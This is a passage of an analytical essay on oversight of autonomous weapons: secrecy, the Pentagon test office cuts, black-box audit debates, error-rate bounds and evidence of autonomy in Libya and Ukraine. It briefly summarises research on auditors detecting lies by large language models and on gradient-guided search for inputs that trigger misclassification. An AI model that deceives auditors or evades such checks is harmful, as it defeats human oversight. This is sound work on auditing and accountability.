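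The US Air Force disclosed that its KC-46A tanker aircraft were ready for missions 62 per cent of the time in 2024, well below its standard. It has declined to give the rate since 2025, according to Defense Daily's *No Word on Whether KC-46 MC Rates Have Improved Since 2024*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Air Force is withholding the rate to keep information from China or to avoid bad publicity.

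A ministry can also leave people uncertain by failing to reply. The British ministry missed the legal deadline of 20 working days for answering a request about three air-defence weapons, Sky Sabre, Sea Ceptor and Land Ceptor. The Commissioner had to order it to respond, according to a summary of the decision, *Ministry of Defence (Central Government)* (2021).

Ambiguity can make the state that relies on it less safe. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about what AI weapons can do has already fuelled an arms race. Policymakers who cannot judge a rival's weapons may overestimate them, for fear of investing too little. Fujimoto and Benz warn that if a military AI system causes an accident during a crisis and a rival takes it for an attack, the system's owner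 will struggle to calm the situation without a convincing explanation of what went wrong.

The argument is most convincing for range, numbers and success rates. A government can keep all of these secret and still state publicly that its munition may attack only military radars.

### Which records need the secrecy?

The owner of the radar-seeking munition would have good reason to protect some records an auditor might request, but much less reason to protect others.

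| Record | Best reason for secrecy | What the owner could probably publish |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, thresholds and signature library | An enemy could evade or mislead the munition, and a competitor could copy it | Very little beyond a general description of how it works |
| Trial results | They show where the munition is weak | Number of trials, broad types of terrain, whether civilian radars were present |
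| Permitted target types | An enemy could disguise a target as something the munition ignores | Broad classes, such as military radars |
| Limits on time and area | An enemy could wait until the munition's time ran out | Whether the software enforces the limits, without the values |
| Attack logs | They may reveal tactics and allied intelligence | An account of a disputed strike, after a delay if necessary |
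| Legal review | Lawyers need to give candid advice | That it took place, when, what it concluded, and any conditions for protecting civilians |

Much of the information for the row on target types is already public. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a person can usually intervene in real time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use published sources to describe Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking loitering munition in service since the late 1980s. An enemy gains almost nothing from an official statement that such a weapon attacks radars.

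A precise list of exclusions is more sensitive. If a government announced that its munition ignores one particular model of civil radar, an enemy might start using that model for military purposes. The government could therefore publish the general rule and show the list to auditors in confidence.

Summarising test conditions requires similar judgement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics. Both humanitarian organisations and an enemy in a tropical country would want to know that. But the owner could state that it had run 200 trials along a busy coast with civilian radars transmitting, without disclosing how the munition performed against jamming.

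The case for hiding whether a legal review took place is weak, as a British case from 2011 shows. The armed forces minister, Nick Harvey, had told Parliament that a ministry review had found the country's depleted-uranium tank rounds permissible under the Geneva Conventions. It then emerged that the review had never happened, according to the campaign group Article 36. Harvey apologised for what he called an error made in good faith and ordered a real review. Campaigners and members of Parliament asked him to conduct it openly, according to Article 36's *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews*.

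In July 2012, Harvey (2012) told Parliament that the legal review of the Charm-3 tank round was complete and that British forces could lawfully use the round in an international armed conflict. His statement disclosed the review's existence and conclusion without revealing how an enemy could defeat the round. It did not let anyone check the lawyers' reasoning, but even a simple confirmation is useful, because the minister had earlier believed in a review that did not exist.

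### Who is allowed to look?

Armed forces do let some people examine their weapons closely. In Britain, serving military lawyers carry out the legal reviews, according to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) states that these reviews assure soldiers, politicians, allies and the British public that the country's weapons are lawful. The ministry also discussed its methods with other states at a 2015 forum that defence industry representatives attended.

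Military testers can usually see trial data and run new trials, because their job is to find faults before soldiers use the system. Allies may receive technical information if they operate the same weapon or need their own forces to work safely alongside it. A buyer can make access a condition of the contract, although a small country may not be able to insist on seeing source code.

Legislators can obtain secret briefings and threaten to withhold money, but the executive still controls much of what they see. Defense Daily has reported that President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on those requests. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that Congress cannot make a disobedient administration comply by law alone and would have to use its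 control of funding, its oversight powers or even impeachment.

Most people with detailed access work for a government that owns the weapon or wants to buy it, and few of them can publish what they learn. The British Ministry of Defence has refused to publish even its internal nuclear safety regulator's annual report, as an ICO decision notice on the 2015–16 report shows. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on whether insiders have enough independence, staff and expertise to do the work.

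### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The United States has an unusually visible internal tester, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to check whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the army, navy or air force whose weapons the office judges. DOT&E is still part of the department that uses the weapons, so its work is not an outside audit. But its staff can see classified data, and its unclassified annual reports gave the public an account of what did not work.

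On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He also gave officials seven days to end the contracts that supplied outside staff (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

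The cut was between 63 and 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilian staff before the order. A table in a GAO report lists authorised civilian posts totalling 89 in May 2025 and 30 in June. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites another page of the same report for a fall from 126 posts to 30. Most accounts leave out that the office later regained some posts, reaching 45 by January 2026 according to the GAO's table.

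The GAO found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining specialists told the GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. For about two months they could not access test data because the contractor managing it had stopped work. They also had fewer secure rooms for handling classified material.

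The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The GAO attributes this to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. As of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the middle tier, a faster acquisition route, according to the letter to Hegseth. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some realistic tests. The GAO's tables do not separate autonomous weapons from other programmes, so they do not show how many such weapons lost this scrutiny.

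DOT&E's staff also warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. They were describing a risk, and they had an interest in stressing it because their office had just lost most of its posts. Missing documentation would also limit outside scrutiny. If no tester notices that the munition confuses two kinds of radar, there is no record of the fault that a court could order released, a legislator could request or an employee could leak.

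The Pentagon removed the annual reports from public view 14 months after the cuts. Military Times reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that readers now need a Defense Department access card. Federal law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that can be distributed without restriction. POGO's Greg Williams told Bloomberg that a 2011 law also requires the department to post such reports online. Officials had taken the reports down once before, briefly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

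Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international standards for testing AI weapons, with each government's own personnel doing the tests. They argue that governments could agree on such standards without disclosing sensitive details. This would meet many of the objections to outside access, but humanitarian organisations would still have to rely on offices like DOT&E. When the Pentagon says it has tested a new munition, these organisations now have more reason to ask whether the testers had the time and expertise to find its faults, but they have no new public report to consult.

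## How much can be inferred from a system's behaviour alone?

Without new test reports, humanitarian organisations can still observe what weapons do in war. How much they can learn from this depends on whether an auditor can judge a system from its inputs and outputs alone. Researchers who audit civilian AI have argued over that question since 2024, mostly with chatbots and hiring software in mind.

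### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests miss too much. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. If an auditor plays 10,000 civilian radar signals to the radar-seeking munition and it ignores them all, the next one might still trigger an attack.

An auditor with white-box access can search for that signal more efficiently. If the munition recognises radars with a neural network, the auditor can calculate how a small change in each measurement, such as the interval between pulses, would affect the network's score for "military". The auditor then changes the signal in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats the process until the score crosses the threshold for an attack. Casper and colleagues report that this method finds weaknesses in image-recognition systems much more effectively than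 an unguided search.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a failure will not occur. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If an auditor finds no trace of a user's politics in the network's internal calculations, the chatbot probably does not adapt its answers to that user's politics. The researchers acknowledge that these inspection methods are still imperfect.

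The developer's test results let an auditor concentrate on conditions the developer left out, and the training data may explain a failure. If the munition attacked a fishing boat's radar, for example, the auditor might find in the training records that an engineer had labelled a recording from a busy harbour as purely naval.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, were more positive about black-box access. They compared it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the design of the untrained model. Developers can produce very different models from the same data or design, so an auditor has to test the finished model to know how it behaves. Cen and Alur compared this to crash-testing a car. They concluded that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it lets the auditor try situations that have not yet occurred. Black-box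 access also exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the same test after the manufacturer redesigns the software.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor can learn nothing about the developers' intentions from a black-box test, and they describe a case in which the training procedure mattered. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread posts that made people angry. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, though an auditor who had read the formula might have questioned it earlier. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. The papers still disagree about what level of access an auditor should accept when the owner refuses to give more.

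### What later experiments found

Cen later helped test the question experimentally. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, their access to the audited model's internals, and the number of queries they received. The value of access depended on the task.

In one task, the auditing networks estimated how differently a model treated two groups on average. More queries reduced the error in their estimates by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the quantity is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An error rate is also an average of outputs, so an auditor who only wanted the munition's error rate would probably gain more from extra trials than from reading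 the code.

In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Auditing networks given only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. They improved when given the model's internal calculations, known as white-box access. An auditor might have the same difficulty if defence ministry staff ran the munition's tests in private and handed over a list of results, so an auditor without white-box access would at least want to be present during the tests.

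Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditing networks could detect lies by four large language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer. But on kinds of lies absent from the training material, the average fell to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. An auditor who has learned to recognise one kind of failure may therefore miss another, whatever the level of access.

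Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found no advantage in white-box access. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted a hidden relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose steeply once a laboratory value passed a threshold. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find this relationship. When Astra had a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 27 runs in which it could see the network's weights and in all 12 in which it could see only predictions.

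These results are encouraging for black-box auditors, but the conditions were favourable. Astra could query the network freely and knew what every input meant. The largest network had 38,401 weights, and the planted relationships were broad patterns rather than rare triggers. The experiment therefore does not show whether black-box auditors could find the kind of failure that worries Casper and colleagues, which ordinary inputs almost never provoke.

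Other work has weakened one of Cen and Alur's arguments, that the results of a black-box audit are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. Developers often let auditors query a model through a programming interface, while the public uses a chatbot with extra instructions, search tools and filters. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), researchers could not reproduce the chatbots' behaviour with the controls available through the programming interface. A munition's receiver might likewise behave differently on a test bench than in flight with the mission software running.

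*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) combines the two positions of 2024. It treats black-box access, preferably with adjustable settings, as the minimum, and recommends deeper access for high-stakes questions. It also notes that developers still decide what access outsiders get.

### Why observation falls below the minimum

Cen and Alur treat the evidence from a black-box audit as a list of pairs, each containing an input the auditor chose and the system's output. Observers in a war neither choose the inputs nor learn which radars the munition ignored. They rarely know even which input led to an attack, because nobody on the ground records the pulses that reach the munition. Post-deployment observation therefore provides less than what Cen and Alur consider the minimum for an informative audit.

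*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how access affects investigations after an incident. In its hypothetical case, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs, and the company that built the model can check whether someone corrupted the training data. A regulator who has only inputs and outputs must infer the cause by probing the system or building an imitation of it, and can report the result only with low confidence. Human rights investigators at a bomb site have less access than this regulator because they can't probe the weapon.

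### What a clean record proves

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against a target. A mistaken strike is an engagement that hits a protected person or object that was not the intended lawful target. Suppose an armed force has used the munition in 300 engagements and nobody has found a mistaken strike. As with the 100 clean trials mentioned earlier, the true error rate could still be above zero.

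If engagements are independent and each has the same probability *p* of being a mistake, the probability of *n* engagements without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent. With any higher error rate, a record with no mistakes would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, which *Missing data as data* calls the "rule of three" and attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

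If a system makes no errors in *n* engagements, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 error-free engagements, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 1 per cent, and lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so 300 error-free engagements would only rule out error rates above about 1.5 per cent.

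All this assumes that outsiders would have noticed any mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If investigators detect a fraction *d* of mistaken strikes, the bound becomes about 3/(*n* × *d*). If they detect one mistake in ten, the bound from 300 engagements rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

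| Engagements with no known mistake | Bound if outsiders detect every mistake | Bound if they detect half | Bound if they detect one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Outsiders seldom know which column applies. *Missing data as data* compares two cities. In the first, 99 per cent of residents report that they have not been burgled, while in the second only 10 per cent do and the rest report nothing. Burglary must be rare in the first city but could be common in the second. Many places in a war zone produce no reports because people flee, telephone networks fail, and the armed force that carried out a strike may control the area afterwards.

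Investigators can sometimes estimate how many mistaken strikes they have missed by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a casualty monitor has documented 12 mistaken strikes and a local group 10, with 6 strikes on both lists. The monitor has found 6 of the local group's 10, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the mistaken strikes, there were about 20. But both lists will probably include a strike on a city hospital and miss one on a remote farm, so this method tends to underestimate the total.

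### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur point out that the result of an audit depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. If the auditor presumes that a system meets the standard, critics have to produce enough evidence to overturn that presumption, which gives an advantage to an owner who releases nothing. Presuming that the system fails the standard gives the owner a reason to release data.

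A New York City law, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of software used in hiring. The rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not say what the auditor should presume before testing. A statistical test can reject that presumption but cannot confirm it. An auditor who presumed that the software was fair could therefore never obtain a significant result in its favour, however much data the employer provided.

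Suppose a government agreed to keep the munition from hitting the wrong object in 1 per cent or more of engagements. If investigators had to prove a violation, the government could prevent them from doing so by disclosing nothing. If the government had to prove compliance at 95 per cent confidence, it would need to document about 300 engagements without a mistake. With one mistake it would need about 470 engagements, and with two about 630.

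A legal review before fielding resembles the stricter arrangement, because the state itself has to determine whether the weapon is lawful. After fielding, an organisation that alleges a pattern of mistakes usually has to prove it without the state's records.

### The missing denominator

Investigators can infer little about a weapon's error rate from the number of known mistakes alone. If they document 12 mistaken strikes by the munition, the error rate is 10 per cent if it has carried out 120 engagements, but 0.1 per cent if it has carried out 12,000. Accurate accounts of the 12 strikes by journalists and campaigners might well give readers the same impression of the weapon in both cases.

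The error rate is even harder to calculate when investigators don't find every mistake. If the 12 known mistakes were only a tenth of the real number, the rate among 12,000 engagements would be 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Investigators can reduce this uncertainty with more fieldwork, but they usually need the armed force to tell them how often it has used the weapon.

Such totals need not reveal much. Until 2023, the Ministry of Defence gave out yearly counts of weapons released from British Reapers, which were denominators of this kind, though for a remotely piloted aircraft. A useful count for the munition would have to separate autonomous engagements from others and include launches that ended without a strike.

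Aggregate counts can also be enough to support a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation of the Dutch tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables counting correct and incorrect decisions for different groups. It could not query the model or see the data behind individual decisions, but the counts served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

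Even with the totals, an auditor would have to choose the right denominator for the error rate. In the earlier example of the busy coast, the munition's errors were 2 per cent of the civilian radars it encountered but about 30 per cent of its matches. For people who live near a civilian radar, the relevant number is how many civilian radars the munition hits in a year, which also depends on how often crews launch it.

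### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Some governments, including Russia before the Review Conference, have argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. To test this claim, researchers would have to compare two error rates, which takes far more data than putting a bound on one.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients given the drug developed liver problems, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 of these patients were likely to develop such problems anyway, so the researchers added a comparison group of patients who had not received the drug. A count of an autonomous weapon's mistakes needs a similar comparison with soldiers, who also hit the wrong targets.

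Suppose the weapon makes a mistake in 1 per cent of engagements and soldiers make one in 2 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 engagements of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. They would expect about 23 mistakes by the weapon and 46 by the soldiers. With 300 engagements of each kind, they would expect only 3 and 6. In about one such comparison in five, the weapon would make at least as many mistakes as the soldiers, even though its true error rate was half theirs.

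Zaccour and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated audits of a model that predicts whether people released from prison will reoffend. In one case, the model disadvantaged Black defendants by 7 percentage points. In more than a tenth of the samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of those of 500, it wrongly appeared to disadvantage white defendants.

A larger sample does not correct a comparison if investigators watch one group more closely than the other. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn of this problem in drug research, where a side effect can seem more common in one group of patients simply because doctors test that group more often. Suppose now that the weapon makes 46 mistakes in 2,300 engagements and the soldiers make 23 in the same number. Ground patrols file reports and meet survivors, so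 investigators learn of 20 of the soldiers' mistakes. The weapon strikes far behind the front, so they learn of only 10 of its mistakes. The weapon would then seem to make half as many mistakes as the soldiers, although it made twice as many.

Commanders may also use autonomous weapons for different tasks than human-controlled ones. Hammad and colleagues note that doctors tend to prescribe certain painkillers to patients who already have a high risk of stomach bleeding, which can make the drugs look like the cause of the bleeding. A similar bias could make autonomous weapons look either safer or more dangerous than they are. The ICRC has reported that armed forces mostly use these weapons where there are no civilians, so a low number of civilian deaths may reflect where commanders choose to use them. If commanders later use them mainly where jamming cuts the radio link to remotely piloted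 drones, the record may look worse because the conditions are harder.

A fair comparison also requires investigators to know which engagements were autonomous. Suppose they study equal numbers of autonomous and other engagements, and misclassify 30 per cent of each. True rates of 1 and 2 per cent would then appear as 1.3 and 1.7 per cent, and the investigators would need about 14,500 engagements of each kind, instead of 2,300, to detect the difference. An outside organisation is unlikely to assemble such a record for one model of weapon.

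### When the weapon or the war changes

The rule of three assumes independent engagements with a constant probability of error. An armed force might fire the 300 munitions in ten salvos of 30, each at a single site in the same weather. If the munitions in a salvo tended to succeed or fail together, the record would be closer to 10 independent engagements than 300. If they always did, the bound would be about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

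**Software updates.** An update can change the weapon without changing its appearance. Suppose the force carries out 25 engagements a month and the manufacturer sends a new signature library every month. After a year, there are 300 clean engagements, but only 25 involved the current library. On their own, these 25 give an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the error rate. The older engagements are still some evidence if the update only added two radars, but outsiders can't tell how much without a description of the changes.

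Researchers who study commercial AI have the same difficulty. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, outsiders who notice a change in a chatbot's behaviour cannot tell whether the change comes from a new model, new instructions or another component. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that providers can update a system without telling anyone, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce what it did the week before. They list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. For a munition, a version number in the attack log would help if the armed force kept the log and let an investigator read it.

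A system's record in one place may not predict its performance in another. At the munition's inland error rate of about 2 per cent, a run of 50 engagements would contain no mistakes about a third of the time. If the armed force then moved the munition to the busy coast, about 15 of the next 50 engagements would hit civilian radars, even with its software unchanged.

An enemy that learns what the munition attacks will probably use its radars less. If both military radars on the coast stopped transmitting, the munition could match only civilian signals, and every attack would be a mistake. The enemy could also put decoy transmitters near homes. A long clean record gives little protection against either change, because the enemy may have used that time to study the weapon.

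Suppose a software fault makes an autonomous munition lock on to an airport radar, but its steering fails and it lands in an empty field. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody reports it. The same software fault could lead another munition to destroy the radar the next day. The owner could find the near miss in the attack log, but outside investigators usually start from reports of damage or casualties, so they may count the attack as free of error or not know that it happened.

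### What observation can establish

War exposes a weapon to combinations of weather, jamming, damage and civilian activity that testers may not have tried. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI in general, a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests did not produce.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The battery's crew fired after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The loss alone proved that the Patriot and its crew could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat under real conditions, but it took a military inquiry to find out how the system had classified the aircraft.

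Observation is also useful for finding repeated failures. If 9 of the 12 known mistaken strikes hit harbour radars at dusk, investigators can reasonably suspect a common cause, even without knowing the total number of engagements. They should first check whether strikes in harbours are simply more likely to be witnessed. They can then ask the manufacturer how the munition responds when many boats switch on their radars at once. An auditor with black-box access could test this in an afternoon, and a manufacturer that refuses to run the test has to explain why.

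A single well-documented case can refute a claim that a failure never happens. If a minister tells parliament that a munition cannot attack a civilian radar, investigators need only one case in which it did. They don't need to know how many times the munition was used or estimate how many cases they missed.

Investigators can sometimes disprove a numerical claim too. Suppose the manufacturer advertises an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and export records indicate that it has delivered 1,000 single-use munitions. Twelve confirmed mistakes would mean an error rate of at least 1.2 per cent, even if the armed force had fired every munition. If it had fired fewer, or if investigators had missed some mistakes, the rate would be higher. At the advertised rate, the chance of 12 or more mistakes from 1,000 munitions fired is less than one in a hundred million.

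Outsiders who have only a count of known mistakes and an upper limit on the number of engagements can therefore show that a weapon is worse than its maker claims, but not that it is as good as claimed, because undetected mistakes could make the true error rate higher. The argument against the manufacturer also depends on attributing all 12 strikes correctly. If a crew deliberately sent some of the munitions to those radars, those strikes might still be unlawful, but they would not be software errors.

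## Can investigators tell whether a weapon chose its own target?

To blame a weapon's software for a mistaken strike, an investigator has to show that the software, rather than a person, selected the target. This is difficult because the two kinds of strike can look the same from the ground.

A strike approved by an operator and one started by software alone could leave identical fragments and craters. For example, two loitering munitions of the same model might each carry a camera, a radio and software that recognises vehicles. In the first, the software outlines a truck on the operator's screen and waits for her to press a button before attacking. In the second, the crew has changed one setting before the flight, and the munition dives at the truck without waiting.

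Kallenborn (2025), who studies drone warfare at King's College London, argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that arms control investigators should concentrate on how armed forces use weapons. Inspectors who suspect a secret nuclear weapons programme can look for large, specialised equipment, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. But a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built sentry guns that fire paintballs on their own. Investigators would therefore try to establish during or after combat whether a weapon had operated autonomously, and other governments could then impose penalties.

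### Signs of autonomy

Kallenborn describes several signs that investigators could look for, and he expects them to be most useful in combination.

Reaction speed is one clue. If a truck drives out of a wood and the munition turns towards it within a tenth of a second, no operator had time to see the truck, decide and send a command. Investigators need a video or sensor recording to measure this, and few strike sites have one. A fast reaction also doesn't prove that the weapon chose its own target. In many drones, a person selects the target and software steers the final approach, so a sudden turn may only mean that the software was following a truck the operator had already chosen.

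The number of drones can also suggest autonomy. People can't control hundreds of them individually, so a large group whose members respond to one another is probably relying on software. Kallenborn notes that drones flying preprogrammed GPS routes could look similar, and that arms controllers have shown little concern about this kind of autonomy. One person may also direct a whole group. At a Turkish military exercise in May 2026, 20 Kargu loitering munitions took off under a single operator's control, flew to the area by themselves and attacked designated targets together, according to their manufacturer, STM (2026). A witness who counted the 20 munitions could not have told whether the operator had designated each target or only the area.

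If the drones adapt during the flight, they are less likely to have been following a fixed route. For example, if defenders shoot down one drone and another immediately takes over its target, nobody could have programmed that as a route, but an operator watching a video feed could have ordered it. Investigators would therefore need to know whether the drones had a working link to an operator. Even without a link, the drones might be adapting through software that avoids obstacles or keeps a formation and has no part in selecting targets.

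Flight logs, images and video from a recovered drone could provide the best evidence. If the operator's last command came at 14:02 and the camera first picked up the truck at 14:09, nobody selected that truck through the control link. But commands may be missing from a log only because the drone did not record them. The people who held the drone could also have altered the file without detection, unless the manufacturer designed the log to reveal tampering.

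Kallenborn regards the lack of any means of receiving remote input as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. Nobody could have selected or changed such a drone's target after launch, but someone could have selected it beforehand, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no receiver either. Other drones receive commands through an optical fibre that unwinds behind them, so they need no antenna and emit no radio signal. Investigators should therefore look for a fibre spool and a list of coordinates before they conclude that the software selected the target. A receiver is only weak evidence of human control, because the crew may have switched the drone to an autonomous mode and never used the link.

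An AI chip is not conclusive either, as Kallenborn acknowledges, because the same chip can help a drone navigate or follow a target that a person selected. He argues that not finding such a chip is strong evidence that a system has no autonomous capabilities. This is reasonable for a drone that has to recognise a truck in a camera image, but not for simpler autonomous weapons such as mines or the radar-seeking munition.

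An example with invented figures shows how investigators can combine the signs. Suppose they collect 100 drones without antennas, of which 60 flew to stored coordinates, 25 trailed an optical fibre and 15 chose their own targets. The missing antenna alone gives a 15 per cent chance that a given drone chose its own target. Setting aside every drone with a fibre spool raises the chance to 20 per cent (15 of 75). Suppose also that all 15 self-targeting drones carry an AI computer, as do 15 of the coordinate-guided ones, which use it to compare the ground below with stored pictures. Finding the computer on one of the remaining drones raises the chance to 50 per cent. To get much further, the investigators have to read the software.

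Kallenborn also suggests looking for evidence beyond the drone. A government may have intercepted orders to use an autonomous mode, and an armed force that regularly uses such a mode will probably have rules and training for it. But intelligence services rarely share intercepted orders with humanitarian organisations, and armed forces decide how much of their training material to publish.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

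The best-known disputed case comes from the Libyan civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo for the Security Council, described a 2020 offensive by Turkish-backed forces allied with the UN-recognised government against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. KPBS (2021) reported that crews can use the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with a warhead, autonomously or manually.

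The Panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. This describes what the weapons could do, but a munition that does not require a link may still have had one, with a person at the other end. The Panel's use of "or" also leaves open whether ordinary armed drones or autonomous weapons carried out a particular attack.

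A footnote lists the sources for this part of the report, including confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, publications by research institutes, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. The Panel did not say which of these supported the sentence about programming. Neither the passage nor the footnote mentions a flight log, an examination of the software or an intercepted order.

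For the Panel's purposes, it hardly mattered which mode the crew used, because delivering the weapon broke the embargo either way. The Panel recorded that it had identified a Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for the transfer. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions remnants of a Kargu-2 found in the country, but remnants can prove that a weapon was present without revealing its settings.

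Many news reports nevertheless presented the case as possibly the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although the Panel never stated that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The next paragraph of the Panel's report contains the phrase "significant casualties". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces an article from The Verge that applied the phrase to Haftar's forces. In the Panel's report, however, the sentence containing the phrase begins with "These" and directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. It most naturally refers to the Pantsirs, so the casualties may have been vehicles.

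Experts disagreed about how much to infer, and the published evidence fits the more cautious view better. Kallenborn told The Verge that the Panel's report "heavily implies" that the attackers used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it sensible to say that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but did not think anyone necessarily knew that it had. He noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

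Turkey denied the claim. Ismail Demir, who headed its defence procurement agency, insisted that the armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM said that an operator must press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited by The EurAsian Times.

These statements describe normal procedure, so they do not establish what a particular crew did in Libya. According to Kallenborn, Demir also acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. In a press release about a newer Kargu that homes in on radio signals, STM called the weapon "fully autonomous" and then described a test in which it dived "under operator control". Both descriptions can be true of a munition with two modes. A log from one of the Libya flights would have been much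 more persuasive than these statements.

The Panel also lists a Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition, which it identified on 6 April 2020 without naming a supplier. A Harpy almost certainly chooses which radars to attack, since its manufacturer advertises it as autonomous. Investigators who find one can therefore infer much more about how its target was chosen from the model alone than they can with a Kargu-2.

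### Russian drones with AI computers

Ukraine has been able to examine much more evidence than the Panel described, because its forces recover many Russian drones. One model, the V2U, shows several of Kallenborn's signs. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, summarises the Ukrainian technical analysis. The drones lacked the communication components an operator would need to control them, and their computers were powerful enough to run AI software. Observers saw them select targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to coordinate.

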